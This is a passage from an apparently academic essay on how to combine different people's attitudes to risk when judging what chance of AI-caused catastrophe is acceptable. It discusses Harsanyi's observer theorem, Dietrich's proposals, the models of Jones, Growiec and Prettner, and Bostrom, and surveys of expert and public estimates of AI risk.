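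Cibinel then argues that adopting a bold attitude to risk is like going surfing, because a bold person accepts a higher chance of ending up badly off across all the choices they might face. We can therefore hold bold people partly responsible for their misfortunes, and give them less priority, even when those misfortunes did not come from a gamble. If a rock falls through Frank's roof and injures him, helping him is more urgent if he is risk-averse than if he is bold.

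This works only if people choose their attitudes to risk in roughly the way they choose to go surfing. If caution is a stable character trait, as Dietrich suggested in support of a constant attitude, it is hard to see why we should hold people responsible for it. Frank's attitude also had no effect on whether the rock fell.

The main objection to the risk-priority view is that it treats people with equal welfare differently when nothing is at risk. Suppose the enthusiast and the skeptic are both at −50 after some disaster, the lower reference level is −25, and we can help only one of them. Raising the skeptic to −25 adds 45.5 to the sum, and raising the enthusiast to −5 adds 45. On this view, we should give the skeptic a gain of 25 rather than give the enthusiast 45, although they are equally badly off and neither has ever taken a gamble. Cibinel had earlier described risk attitudes as intuitively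 irrelevant to choices like this. Dietrich also thinks that rewarding people for being risk-averse is ethically unjustified. Cibinel's defences make the priority easier to understand, but someone who finds the unequal treatment unfair has good reason to give up one of the other principles instead.

### Behind the veil of ignorance

In Harsanyi's other argument for utilitarianism, we evaluate a society without knowing who in it we will be. The result is now called the impartial observer theorem. Mongin and Pivato note that his 1953 paper sketches it in only a few lines. Grant, Kajii and colleagues explain it in more detail in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (2009).

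The observer faces two lotteries. An imaginary one decides which person she will be, and a real one decides what happens to society. Harsanyi assumed that when she imagines being a particular person, she adopts that person's preferences about the real lottery. He also assumed that everyone maximizes expected utility, including the observer when she considers both lotteries together. If zᵢ is her chance of being person i and Uᵢ(L) is that person's expected utility from lottery L, she must value a society by

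z₁U₁(L) + … + zₙUₙ(L)

With an equal chance of being anyone, she adds up their vNM utilities.

The observer's imaginary lottery and the real lotteries of the enthusiast and the skeptic all enter the same sum, so it is unclear whose attitude to risk she is using. Suppose she is indifferent between being the enthusiast and being the skeptic in the catastrophe, and likewise in the good future. If we set the catastrophe at 0 and the good future at 1, the status quo has a utility of 0.5 for the enthusiast and 0.9 for the skeptic. She must therefore think it much better to live under the status quo as the skeptic than as the enthusiast. Harsanyi's assumptions do not allow her to hold that the two are equally well off in all three outcomes and differ only in how cautious they are.

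Grant and colleagues avoid this by applying the independence axiom more narrowly. Each person satisfies it for the real lotteries that they face, and the observer satisfies it for the imaginary lotteries that she faces. She still adopts each person's preferences about real lotteries. The result is

z₁φ₁(U₁(L)) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ(L))

where φᵢ is an increasing function that converts person i's expected utility into the observer's own assessment of how good it is to be that person. Harsanyi's rule is the special case in which every φᵢ is a straight line.

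If the observer assesses sure outcomes by their welfare, φᵢ converts vNM utility back into welfare. For the AI gamble, φᵢ(Uᵢ(L)) is then the sure welfare that person i finds as good as the gamble. An observer with an equal chance of being the enthusiast or the skeptic adds these levels with equal weights, which is the earlier rule with a threshold of about 28%. The skeptic's caution counts when the skeptic faces a risk, but it gives the skeptic no priority in sure outcomes. Fleurbaey and Zuber's theorem implies that this rule violates statewise dominance.

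The functions φᵢ also reflect the observer's view of fairness. Suppose only one of two people can have some good, and the observer imagines having an even chance of being either. Harsanyi's observer doesn't care whether society gives the good to a particular person or tosses a coin for it, because her chance of getting it is one half either way. Someone who thinks everybody deserves a real chance may prefer the coin toss. Grant and colleagues prove that the observer always prefers real chances to imaginary chances of being one person or another exactly when every φᵢ is concave, provided people never all agree about which of two lotteries is better.

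This concern can conflict with respect for caution. The skeptic's vNM utility is a concave function of welfare, so the function that converts it back into welfare is convex. If everybody is very averse to risk and the observer is not, she may prefer a society that settles people's fates before they are born, because nobody there has to live with uncertainty, even though such a society gives people few real chances.

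We could also have the observer use a single risk attitude of her own for all the risks behind the veil. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak combines this approach with a principle about risk-taking to argue that the interests of relatively worse-off people matter more. How much a person's interests count then depends on how well off they are compared with others. Buchak (2026) argues that distributing benefits is closely tied to taking risks on another person's behalf, whether or not we know that person's attitude to risk.

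### Letting everyone's attitude count

We could also combine everyone's attitudes to risk. Eden (2020), in *Welfare Analysis with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences*, starts from the common practice of treating inequality as a lottery over people's positions, and asks whose preferences we should use to evaluate that lottery. Eden proposes a procedure with many rounds, in which we build each round's lottery from the certainty equivalents that people gave in the round before.

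To apply this idea to welfare, suppose one person is at 50 and the other at −50. We ask the enthusiast and the skeptic what guaranteed level of welfare would be as good as an even chance of 50 or −50. The enthusiast says 0 and the skeptic says about −34.5. We then ask the same question about an even chance of those two levels, and they say about −17.3 and −23.2. After a few more rounds, both answers settle at about −20.3, so this unequal society is as good as one in which both people are at that level.

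The result is the same whether the enthusiast or the skeptic is at 50, since the first lottery is the same. The skeptic's caution makes society more averse to inequality without giving the skeptic priority over the enthusiast. In the AI gamble, everyone has the same welfare in each outcome, so there is no inequality once we know the result. But we could start the procedure from the sure level of welfare that each person finds as good as the gamble. They would then accept up to about a 23% chance of catastrophe.

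Dietrich combines attitudes to risk more directly, comparing several ways to extend a sum of welfare to risky choices. Two are the rules we compared earlier: adding up expected welfare (a threshold of 50%) and adding up certainty equivalents (28%). Dietrich finds it hard to choose between them. Neutrality to risk suits a utilitarian, who already adds welfare across people without regard to its distribution. But it seems odd for society to be neutral to risk if all its members are averse to it.

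He therefore suggests risk-impartial utilitarianism, in which society ranks sure outcomes by total welfare and applies its members' average intrinsic risk attitude to that total. The enthusiast's attitude is 0 and the skeptic's is −r, where r is (ln 9)/50, so the average is −r/2. The two people's total welfare is −100 in the catastrophe, 0 under the status quo and +100 in the good future. For a constant attitude, the utility lost in the catastrophe is

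e^((r/2) × 100) = e^(50r) = 9

times the utility gained in the good future. Society's threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The pair is as cautious as the skeptic alone, although only half of its members are cautious.

In larger groups the effect is extreme. Suppose there are n people, half of them skeptics, and all share one fate. The average attitude is still −r/2, but the total gain or loss is now 50n. The loss in utility is e^((r/2) × 50n), or 9^(n/2), times the gain, and the threshold is

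p* = 1/(1 + 9^(n/2))

The threshold is 1.2% with four people and less than 0.002% with ten. It approaches zero as the population grows, even though no individual would refuse a 10% chance of catastrophe.

An attitude to risk that suits gains and losses of 50 implies extraordinary caution about gains and losses of 50 million. We could apply the average attitude to average welfare rather than total welfare. For a fixed population, the two measures rank sure outcomes the same way. With average welfare, the gain and loss are 50 however many people there are. The loss in utility is then three times the gain, so the threshold is a 25% probability of loss.

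But average welfare has the opposite problem when people face separate risks. Suppose each person takes their own independent gamble, with the same chance of catastrophe for everyone. If society applies the average attitude to total welfare, it accepts up to 25% whatever the size of the population. If it applies that attitude to average welfare, good and bad results largely cancel out in a large group, so society becomes almost neutral to risk. The table shows the thresholds when half the people are skeptics:

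| Number of people | Total welfare, one shared fate | Average welfare, one shared fate | Total welfare, separate fates | Average welfare, separate fates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 25% | 25% | 36.6% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 25% | 25% | 43.2% |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 25% | 25% | 47.3% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | 25% | 25% | 49.7% |

Both versions can go against the preferences of everyone affected. If two skeptics face a single gamble with the same outcome for both, the total-welfare version rules out any chance of catastrophe above 1.2%, although both skeptics would accept up to 10%. If many skeptics face separate gambles, the average-welfare version allows almost a 50% chance of catastrophe for each of them, although every one of them would refuse.

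## What does this do to estimates of acceptable AI risk?

We chose the enthusiast's 50% and the skeptic's 10% to keep the arithmetic simple. Economists have tried to calculate such thresholds from figures on consumption and the value of life. Their models usually give society a single utility function, so they don't need to put different people's utilities on a common scale. But the results depend heavily on how curved that function is.

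### Growth against a chance of extinction

Most later work starts from a model built by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks when we should continue the rapid progress of AI and when to stop. The calculations below come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In its simplest model, each year of running an advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it, and if humanity survives, people keep the higher consumption forever. Jones says he made up the 1% for illustration.

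Everyone has the same utility from consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

or ū + ln c if γ is 1. This is constant relative risk aversion again, with γ in place of the earlier η. Death has a utility of 0, and the constant ū makes life better than death.

To choose ū, Jones uses the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c)

American policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6 today. Jones adjusts ū so that v has this value for every γ.

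Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of losing lives worth v. Running the AI is worthwhile until 0.01 × v reaches 0.10, when v has risen from 6 to 10. Set today's consumption to 1. With log utility, v is 6 + ln c, so consumption must rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, before v reaches 10. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

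| γ | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become about 50 times richer. If the yearly risk is 2%, society doesn't run the AI at all for any γ in the table, because 0.02 × 6 is already more than 0.10.

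The 33% figure is the risk society would choose to take if it could stop whenever it liked, so it isn't a threshold in our sense. If the 55-fold rise were a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would raise utility from 6 to 10, and society would accept a risk of up to 40%.

Jones calculates true thresholds in a second model, where the AI carries a one-time risk and then raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. He also considers a "singularity" that immediately makes consumption infinite, and an AI that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year.

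| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies little more risk than 10% growth because utility has a ceiling of 7 and is already at 6. Reaching the ceiling would justify a risk of 1/7, or 14%, if consumption would otherwise stay constant. Jones's figure is half of that because people would keep getting richer without AI.

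This ceiling doesn't apply to the value of longer lives. In Jones's model, future years lose value at 2% a year, half from discounting and half from mortality. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of life a third more valuable. That alone would justify a risk of 25%, whatever γ is. So γ matters much less when the main benefit of AI is a longer life.

### What γ stands for

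Jones attributes the low thresholds for γ = 2 and 3 to the falling marginal utility of consumption, but he also describes people with a high γ as very risk-averse. Under expected utility, γ represents both the fall in marginal utility and the aversion to risk, so a γ of 2 can be explained in the same two ways as the skeptic's 0.9.

Dietrich's assumptions imply that welfare is logarithmic in consumption for people with constant relative risk aversion. If they hold, a 50-fold rise in consumption adds the same welfare whatever a person's γ. The rise then adds less vNM utility for a person with γ = 2 than for a person with log utility only because the person with γ = 2 is averse to risk in welfare.

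The same number, the curvature of the utility function, also determines how willing people are to shift consumption from one period to another. Growiec and Prettner (2025) note this in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where their later model uses the same kind of function. They see no obvious reason why this willingness should match people's prudence about extinction.

The meaning of γ doesn't affect the threshold if everyone has the same γ, but when people have different values of γ, it affects what the sum of their utilities represents.

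### Adding people with different curvature

Jones remarks that people with different values of γ will feel very differently about AI, but he does not combine their utilities. We can do this in a one-shot version of his model, which is our own simplification. Today's consumption is 1, the good outcome raises it to 50 for everyone, and extinction has a utility of 0. We write Jones's function as

u(c) = 6 + (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ)

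or 6 + ln c if γ is 1. Everyone then has a utility of 6 today and a marginal utility of 1. They all value an extra dollar equally, and they all value a year of life at six years of consumption.

| γ | Utility today | Utility of the good outcome | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 55 | 89% |
| 1 | 6 | 9.91 | 39% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.98 | 14% |

Suppose a person with γ = 0 and a person with γ = 2 decide together by adding their expected utilities. Their joint threshold is the average of their individual thresholds, weighted by the difference in utility between extinction and the good outcome for each person. These differences are 55 and 6.98, so the first person counts about eight times as much, and the pair accepts a risk of up to 81%. At a risk of 80%, the gamble raises the first person's expected utility by 5 and lowers the second's by 4.6, so the total rises.

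If we instead give both people's utilities the same range, as in relative utilitarianism, the threshold is 52%. If we scale their utilities so that their gains are equal, the cautious person counts about six times as much as the bold one, and the threshold is 24%.

A few bold people can dominate a larger group. If one person in ten has γ = 0 and the rest have γ = 2, maximizing the sum of utilities means accepting a risk of up to 49%, compared with 22% on the equal-range (0 to 1) scale. If the good outcome is a 500-fold rise in consumption, one bold person in a hundred is enough to bring the threshold to 50%. On the 0 to 1 scale, by contrast, the enthusiast's weight shrinks towards zero as the good outcome improves.

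Linear utility is an extreme assumption, and Jones concentrates on γ of 1 or more. For a person with log utility and a person with γ = 2, summing their utilities gives a threshold of 29%, and scaling them to equal ranges first gives 27%. So the choice of scale may matter little if the curvature of people's utility varies only within the range economists usually consider, although the two people's own thresholds still differ by 25 percentage points.

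### Why the cautious person now weighs less

When we matched the enthusiast and the skeptic on the marginal utility of welfare at the status quo, the skeptic had about twice the enthusiast's weight. But here, matching marginal utility at today's consumption gives the cautious person much less weight than the bold one.

The results differ because the two cases treat the bad outcome differently. In the earlier case, the catastrophe lay on a steep part of the skeptic's curve, far down, so the skeptic lost 182 in utility and the enthusiast lost 50. Here the curves describe consumption, and extinction is not a point on them. We gave everyone the same value of life, so everyone loses 6 in utility from extinction. Only the gains differ, and they are smaller when the curve bends more. Matching marginal utility and the value of life therefore has the same effect as the equal-loss scale, which also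 favoured the enthusiast in the earlier case.

We can restore the earlier pattern by replacing extinction with a collapse in which everyone survives on a hundredth of today's consumption. The person with γ = 0 would lose 0.99 and the person with γ = 2 would lose 99. The cautious person now has twice the weight, and the pair's threshold is 33%. But with γ = 2, utility is negative below a seventh of today's consumption, so this person would consider the collapse much worse than extinction. Few economists would trust the function so far from the incomes they used to estimate it.

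A person can also have a low threshold because they value life highly. Someone with log utility who values a year of life at 24 years of consumption has a threshold of 14%, the same as the person with γ = 2. These two cautious people would give the same answer to a question about this gamble, but they have very different weights. If we pair each of them with the log-utility person from the table, the joint threshold is 29% when the caution comes from γ and 21% when it comes from the value of life.

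### The value of life in later estimates

The value of life also explains much of the difference between Jones's thresholds and more recent ones. Growiec and Prettner (April 2026 version) ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth. In their central example, the planner discounts the future by 3% a year and a successful AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%.

With log utility, the planner accepts up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With a curvature of 1.5, the highest acceptable risk is 0.28%. The paper's table gives this figure as the fraction 0.0028, but the text prints it as 0.0028%. With a curvature of 2, the highest acceptable risk is about one in 87,000.

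These figures look far more cautious than Jones's, but Growiec and Prettner do not hold the value of life fixed. They set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. We can use this to work out how much a year of life is worth in their model, and what the thresholds would be with Jones's value of 6 and the same growth and discount rates:

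| Curvature | Threshold in Growiec and Prettner | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Threshold with a value of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

A value of 47,000 would mean that someone consuming $40,000 a year values one year of life at nearly $2 billion. With a more realistic value, greater curvature still lowers the threshold substantially, but not almost to zero. Someone who read the original column as the effect of risk aversion alone would greatly overestimate that effect.

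Growiec and Prettner say nobody knows how differences in these preferences would add up across humanity, and call this "uncharted territory". They prefer a curvature above 1 because most estimates for individuals are in that range. But they suggest a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take existential risks. A curvature of 1 or less would partly represent that situation. Jones raises a similar concern in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, where he points out that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

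People who disagree about the gamble may still agree about paying to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight.

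For small risks, this kind of calculation depends mostly on the value of life and hardly on γ. In our one-shot version, the people with γ of 0, 1 and 2 would permanently give up 6.0%, 5.8% and 5.7% of their consumption, respectively, to remove a 1% chance of extinction. They would therefore nearly agree on a safety budget, even though their thresholds for the AI gamble range from 14% to 89%. The choice of scale would barely affect the budget either.

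### Years of life and a status quo that isn't safe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the gamble's outcomes in years of life instead of consumption. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive today will otherwise die. He counts only the interests of people who already exist.

Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would let them live for 1,400 more. That is roughly the life expectancy of someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

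(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. If a successful launch extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

These limits assume that people are risk-neutral over years of life. Someone might instead value L remaining years at √L, because later years matter less to them or because they dislike gambling with their life. Their limit would be 83% for the 1,400-year life and 18% for the 60-year one. Bostrom's paper also includes models in which each extra year adds less value than the last, and he concludes that high risks are often still worth accepting. This curvature is separate from Jones's γ, because a person could be very cautious about consumption and quite willing to take risks with length of life. A single measure of risk aversion would misrepresent one of the two attitudes.

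Bostrom's approach also shows that people can have different thresholds without having different attitudes. Suppose a successful AI would give everyone 20 more years of life. A person with 10 years left would accept a risk of up to 67%, and a person with 60 years left would accept up to 25%. If we add up their expected years of life, the threshold for the pair is 36%. If we instead rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, each year counts 2.7 times as much for the person with 10 years left, and the threshold is 46%. Years of life already give us a common unit for the two people, and equalizing their ranges discards it.

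Income has a similar effect. In our one-shot version with γ = 2, a person who consumes half the average would accept a 28% risk for a 50-fold rise in their own consumption, while a person who consumes twice the average would accept only 7%. For this reason, Jones expects poorer people and countries to be more willing to gamble.

The option of waiting complicates all these thresholds. Someone who would accept a 10% risk today rather than never launch may still want to wait if the risk is falling. In Bostrom's basic model, the drawback of waiting is that some people die before the launch. For the average person with 40 years left, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 10% to below about 7.8%. For someone with 10 years left, the risk would have to fall below about 0.6%. In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually a few years at most when the starting risk is moderate. It is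 longer if people discount the future and life after the launch is no better than life now.

Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent, for each individual, to the certain death of a randomly chosen 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the threshold for acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner also suspect that humanity should be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk death, because a population can recover from individual deaths by having children. Someone with this concern cares about more than their own life, so their low threshold need not come from risk aversion.

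### Disagreement about the odds

Real enthusiasts and skeptics often disagree about the facts, unlike the hypothetical pair, who agree about all the probabilities. A person's support for an AI project shows only that they expect a lower risk than they would accept. Someone who expects a 30% chance of catastrophe and would accept 20% opposes the project, and so does someone who expects 5% and would accept 1%.

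Beliefs about the risk vary enough to explain most such disputes by themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees surveyed before a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate in the 40–60% range for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

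The Harvard audience chose to attend, and the two questions were worded slightly differently, so we can't infer much about the wider public from the gap. But the two figures can illustrate how beliefs about the risk affect the decision. In our one-shot version, all three people would accept the gamble at a risk of 5%, but at 50% the people with γ of 1 and 2 would refuse it and the person with linear utility would still accept.

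People also disagree about the benefits. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares what US adults and employees of the AI company Anthropic expected from AI. Among the adults, 39% thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the employees. More than half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Yet the two groups made a similar connection between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment. In this respect, they seem to have shared a view of the economy but had different expectations about the technology.

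A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees. It also reports that when Anthropic's economic model turns their answers into forecasts of US economic growth in 2030, the median forecast is 5.4% for the adults and 17.1% for the employees.

Suppose each group expected its rate of growth to last, and put both rates into Jones's simple model with a 1% yearly risk of extinction. At 5.4%, society should never run the AI, because each year's benefit is less than the 6% expected loss from extinction risk. At 17.1%, a society with log utility should run it for 65 years and accept a 48% risk. With γ = 2, it should run it for 5.6 years and accept a 5.4% risk. Someone who saw only the two groups' decisions might conclude that one group was much bolder, although we gave both the same utility function and the same view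 of the danger.

Agreement can mislead us too. Suppose the enthusiast believes the chance of catastrophe is 40% and the skeptic believes it is 5%. Both support the gamble, since each expects a risk below their own threshold. But if the enthusiast is right about the odds, the risk is four times the skeptic's threshold and above the 30% limit for the pair under relative utilitarianism. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

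In a purer case, two people disagree about whether a world without jobs would be better than one where people still work. A project will lead to one of these worlds, and each person thinks there is a 90% chance that it will be the one they prefer. Each gives their preferred world a utility of 1, the other world 0 and the status quo 0.5. Both favour the project, since each expects a utility of 0.9 from it. But if they agreed on the probabilities, whatever those were, their expected utilities would add up to exactly 1, the same as the status quo, so all of the apparent benefit comes from their disagreement about which world is likely.

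The Pareto principle in Harsanyi's theorem is therefore much less convincing when people have different beliefs. If we want a sum of utilities to reflect what people want, we need to use the same probabilities for everybody. Asking people whether they support an AI project does not give us the utilities we need for that calculation.

### What surveys have asked

Most surveys on AI measure expectations, general attitudes or policy preferences. For example, Pew Research Center (2025) found that AI experts were far more positive about the technology's potential than the American public was. This could mean that the experts expect better outcomes, that they like the same outcomes more, or that they mind the risks less.

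Some surveys come closer to the question. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next decade or two, how great the impact of extinction would be, and whether we should speed up AI progress, keep the current pace, slow down or pause indefinitely. A person's belief and preferred policy loosely limit what their highest acceptable risk could be. If someone expects a 5% chance of extinction and wants to go faster, they presumably accept at least that risk. But someone who expects 5% and wants to slow down may think that a delay would make AI safer, as in Bostrom's models.

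*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had 1,100 participants rate possible developments for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. They considered it somewhat likely that humans would lose control of AI within ten years, and rated this as risky and bad. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults about the benefits, risks and probabilities of advanced AI and their overall position on it. These ratings show which outcomes people fear. To calculate a threshold, we would also need to know how much a person would gain from a good outcome compared with what they would lose in a bad one.

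No published study seems to have measured how much AI risk different people would accept and then combined their answers. The thresholds in this literature come from assumed utility functions, whose curvature economists estimated mainly from decisions about work, saving and investment. Those decisions involve changes in consumption much smaller than a 50-fold rise, and none involves extinction.

Researchers could adapt the standard gamble for a survey. They would describe the good outcome and the catastrophe in detail, tell people to take the stated probabilities as given, and find the highest risk they would accept. Separately, they would ask how likely people think the catastrophe really is. If researchers left the good outcome vague, people who expect more from AI would accept more risk, and their optimism would be mistaken for a greater tolerance for risk.

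It would also help to ask about several good outcomes. If consumption rose 500-fold instead of 50-fold, the threshold in our one-shot version would go up from 39% to 51% for the person with log utility, but only from 14.0% to 14.3% for the person with γ = 2. For the person who has log utility and values life more highly, it would go up from 14% to 21%. A second question could therefore distinguish the two cautious people, but we still could not tell whether the person with γ = 2 dislikes risk or has little use for more money.
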